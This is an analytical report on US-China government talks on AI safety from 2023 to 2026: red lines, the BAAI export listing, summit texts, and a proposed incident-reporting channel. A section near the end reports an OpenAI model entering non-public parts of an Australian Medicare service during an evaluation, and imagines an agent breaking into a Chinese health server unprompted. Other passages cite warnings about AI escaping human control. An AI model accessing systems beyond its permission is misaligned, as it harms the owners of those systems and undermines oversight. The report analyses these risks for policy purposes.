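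Chinese leaders also had other sources of advice. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and later warned that self-improving AI might escape human control, did not sign any of the first four statements. In July 2026 Xi Jinping made his first known reference to losing control of AI, but a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he was worried about alignment as safety researchers understand it. An essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's own judgment and power.

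The main argument against expecting much from the talks is that the signatories can bind neither their employers nor their states. In March 2024 they said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In April 2026 they wrote that the most advanced systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, so developers had continued towards that limit, if not past it.

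Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of conversations around China's main AI conference, found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. The authorities they answer to care mostly about information security and political content. By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments, but Concordia AI found their descriptions of what they had done fairly generic.

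Concordia AI reported that in the autumn of 2026 Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and ByteDance set up a new safety department. Z.ai's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research had both signed the Beijing red lines, but more than two years earlier. By the time of these changes, China's AI regulator had itself begun to warn about loss of control, which seems a likelier reason for the companies to act.

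### The US listing of BAAI

The US Commerce Department added BAAI to the Entity List on 25 March 2025, a year after BAAI hosted the scientists. The list names foreign organisations that the government considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the decision in the Federal Register on 28 March as *Additions to the Entity List* (2025).

The stated reason was that BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired, or tried to acquire, American goods "in support of China's military modernization". The department said the two had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". It accused them jointly and gave no examples, so the notice does not show which of them made what. The notice lists addresses for both on the same floor of a Beijing building. The charge could be true and BAAI's interest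 in safety still sincere, since one institute can do both military and safety work.

Sending BAAI anything covered by US export rules now requires a licence, which the Commerce Department refuses by default. The rules apply to software and technical data as well as chips, and for BAAI they extend to some products made outside the United States. They do not cover published research, so American scientists can still read BAAI's papers and discuss them with the people who wrote them. A joint project that involved unpublished code or American hardware would be much harder.

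BAAI criticised the decision and asked the department to reverse it. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025) quotes BAAI as calling AI "a shared resource for humanity, akin to electricity".

Two months earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, whose chief executive had signed in Beijing and whose chief scientist, Tang Jie, had signed in Venice. Nobody from BAAI signed the Shanghai statement that July. The listing may have been one reason, but it did not legally prevent anyone from signing, and Tang signed the Global Call two months later.

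The Chinese contacts whom Asia Society interviewed in 2026 asked for removal from the list more than for any other gesture of goodwill. They described it as a small concession for Washington that would be highly symbolic for Beijing. It may be harder than they suggested, because the committee that runs the list, with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

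## Talks between the two governments, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China first signed a joint warning about advanced AI on 1 November 2023, at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. China was represented by Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had spoken at the June conference where Altman called for cooperation.

### From Bletchley to Lima

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify shared risks and develop policies against them, but set no deadlines and left each country to choose its own rules. China had no part in the second day's plan for a smaller group of governments and companies to test new models before release. The British government announced the summit three days before Altman spoke, so his speech cannot have prompted it.

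Two weeks later President Biden and President Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while several Chinese ministries supported China's. It argues that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once seen climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

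The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. MacCarthy and Schonander write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the meeting stalled, and they recommend that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts.

Biden and Xi made the most concrete commitment of this period in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers the final decision but doesn't address AI that analyses radar data or recommends targets, though a person who has four minutes to act on a machine's advice may have very little control. The leaders also didn't agree on any way to check compliance.

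### Two years without talks

The two governments held no second round of talks after Geneva. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by a scholar at Tsinghua University, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without another official dialogue on AI.

Neither government published a reason, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Biden left office two months after Lima. Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI safety and made beating China the aim of American policy, and in the spring of 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other above 100%. But the Biden administration had let eight months pass after Geneva without a second round, which suggests the talks were in trouble before Trump took office.

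One useful result of the tariff war was a group of officials who met regularly. Fudan University scholars note that diplomacy and science had shaped the first round of AI talks, whereas trade negotiators were coordinating the new one. The scholars considered this practical because the trade teams had the most stable channel available. They also expected it to pull the AI talks towards trade questions such as export controls.

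### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

On 19 May 2026, a few days after Trump visited Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The announcement did not include a date, subject or list of participants.

The two sides explained the new talks in opposite ways. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American trade team, did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* quotes his plan to put in American best practices and values "and then roll those out to the world". Asia Times (2026) reports that two months later, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared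 China was gaining the upper hand.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. In a statement carried in National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue within the trade mechanism but did not describe its content. Bessent said the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

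Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning he met Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump's post is a poor guide to what his officials were doing, because his Treasury secretary had just proposed a new safeguard.

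At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that there were no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) says that remarks by Altman and other AI executives that month "helped set the stage" for the summit. Given the dates, the remarks played a supporting part at most. The presidents had agreed in May on a dialogue, and by 21 July Reuters was reporting plans for a September session, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent was discussing the incident channel with Chinese officials on the weekend of 19 September,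 before OpenAI published its standards paper and Altman spoke at the UN. Altman's one-page proposal came earlier, on 11 September, but the summit adopted none of its rules. The AI passages in the two governments' texts do not mention him or his 2023 speech.

### Two versions of one agreement

Each government published its own account instead of a joint text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese passages. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) prints the full Chinese list, where AI is seventh of eight items.

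| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

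The two governments' texts match closely enough to show that officials had negotiated the wording. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", but China's text uses "AI" throughout. Superintelligence in the usual sense does not exist yet, so no system could cause an "SI incident". Unless the White House always uses its term for AI in general, a government could use the ambiguity to avoid reporting an incident.

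Both texts commit the governments to exchange views and set up a channel, but neither defines an incident or specifies when the channel must open. The Chinese list separately records that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An attack by an AI system on a military network could therefore be handled through either the governments' channel or the military one.

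The vagueness was due at least partly to a lack of time. On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said the schedule had been very tight and that the two sides planned to take up specifics in November. The post, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggests that the governments first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which behaviour by a model amounts to serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report. The post shows that people close to the Chinese side had seen the same gaps as American reporters, though it isn't an official negotiating position.

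### November: Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned against illusions about how far the countries' interests differed.

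In the official record, the closest thing to Altman's 2023 suggestion is an exchange of testing methods, but this was an American expectation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority as topics.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman replied that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles in AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理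 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting despite friction over chips. At the wider summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting.

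The next day Bessent announced something more definite, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries Reuters' report, quotes him as saying both that humans take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that no "major military operation" starts without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Reuters also mentions "other safeguards" without naming any.

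In either version, the understanding covers more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. The evidence for it is weaker, because it comes from an American official's televised account of a conversation, while in Lima the leaders themselves affirmed a specific sentence. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

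There is no public sign that the dialogue's November session took place. The governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Nobody has published a list of participants or an outcome. Officials may have met privately, or may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the session, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

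### What would happen after a breach

The incident channel is easiest to judge by imagining its use in a case like a recent breach in Australia. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government didn't hear of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

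Suppose the same thing happens to a provincial health authority in China. An American company's agent, looking for some figures, gets in through a weakness in the authority's server. Chinese engineers notice an intruder with an American IP address.

Washington would first have to decide whether this counted as an incident. Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents and of ones that affect national security, and the stolen figures might be harmless. The method could still be alarming, because an agent that broke into a health server unprompted might break into a power station next. The case would meet a threshold based on loss of control but not one based on damage, and the published terms contain neither. They also leave open whether the channel covers deliberate attacks, and Bessent has accused China of having "dangerous" models that people use for such attacks.

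The government can pass on only what it knows, so a direct line between the capitals doesn't help if the company takes three months to report the breach, as in Australia. The channel therefore depends on domestic reporting rules in both countries, which the September texts don't cover.

The line would also need staff on duty at both ends to send and read messages. Bessent and He Lifeng run the dialogue, but finance and trade officials do not normally investigate intrusions. Neither government has named an office to handle the messages or said whether it would staff the line around the clock.

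Deciding what the warning should say is even harder. China would want to know which model was responsible, whether it was still running, what it had copied and how it got in. Explaining how it got in would help Chinese engineers repair the server, but it would also show a rival what an unreleased American model can do and reveal a weakness that American servers might share. Washington could say only that there had been an accident, but Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it, because a spy agency caught in the same server would say the same thing.

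The terms also do not specify what follows an alert. The company might have to shut the agent down and preserve its logs, and China might want to inspect them. The United States would want some assurance that admitting an accident would not bring sanctions or a cyberattack, since otherwise its safest course might be to say nothing. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche points out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the countries have no shared understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy gives the same warning about cyber incidents involving AI.

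The channel could still be useful even if most of these questions remain unanswered. A short message sent within hours would give Chinese officials another explanation to consider before they settled on the worst one.

### The argument over distrust

The Economist has argued that mutual distrust will defeat US–Chinese cooperation on AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made a similar argument to ABC News. She said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Each would also have to trust that the other was not secretly continuing its AI work.

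People who favour talks reply that rivals have managed limited cooperation before. China Daily quotes an expert named Teng, who points out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely. They opened a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. Teng would limit cooperation on AI to shared dangers such as cybercrime, attacks by non-state groups and crisis communication, and calls it "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession.

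The Cold War examples support some kinds of agreement much better than others. A hotline requires very little trust, because each side can benefit from a message even if it doubts it. Limits on missiles required more trust, and the superpowers relied on satellites to count launch sites. Nobody has an equivalent way to count secret training runs. Distrust may well defeat Altman's one-page agreement, or the scientists' red lines, without preventing an incident channel.

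But even modest arrangements can fail for political reasons. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military ones because the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. If Geopolitechs is right that Beijing saw the first AI dialogue much as it saw the climate talks, it might suspend this one just as readily.

Much also depends on how seriously China takes the danger. In his speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi warned about loss of control and called for shared rules and technical standards. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The party chooses carefully what to print in Qiushi, so the essay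 is good evidence that the subject has become respectable among Chinese officials, though weaker evidence that China would let foreigners inspect its laboratories.

China's statements also serve its other interests. In July it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. Roytburg notes that Xi's language about human control lets Beijing present itself as the responsible power, and lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in Washington. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", an argument that suits China well.

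Chips are therefore the issue most likely to end the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to exclude export controls and cover only a modest exchange of technical practices. That would protect it from bargaining, but trade negotiators run the talks, and the change would remove the subject China cares about most. Bessent insisted after Shenzhen that competition would not affect the military understanding. Xi still met Trump three days after the new chip restrictions and again asked for cooperation on safety.
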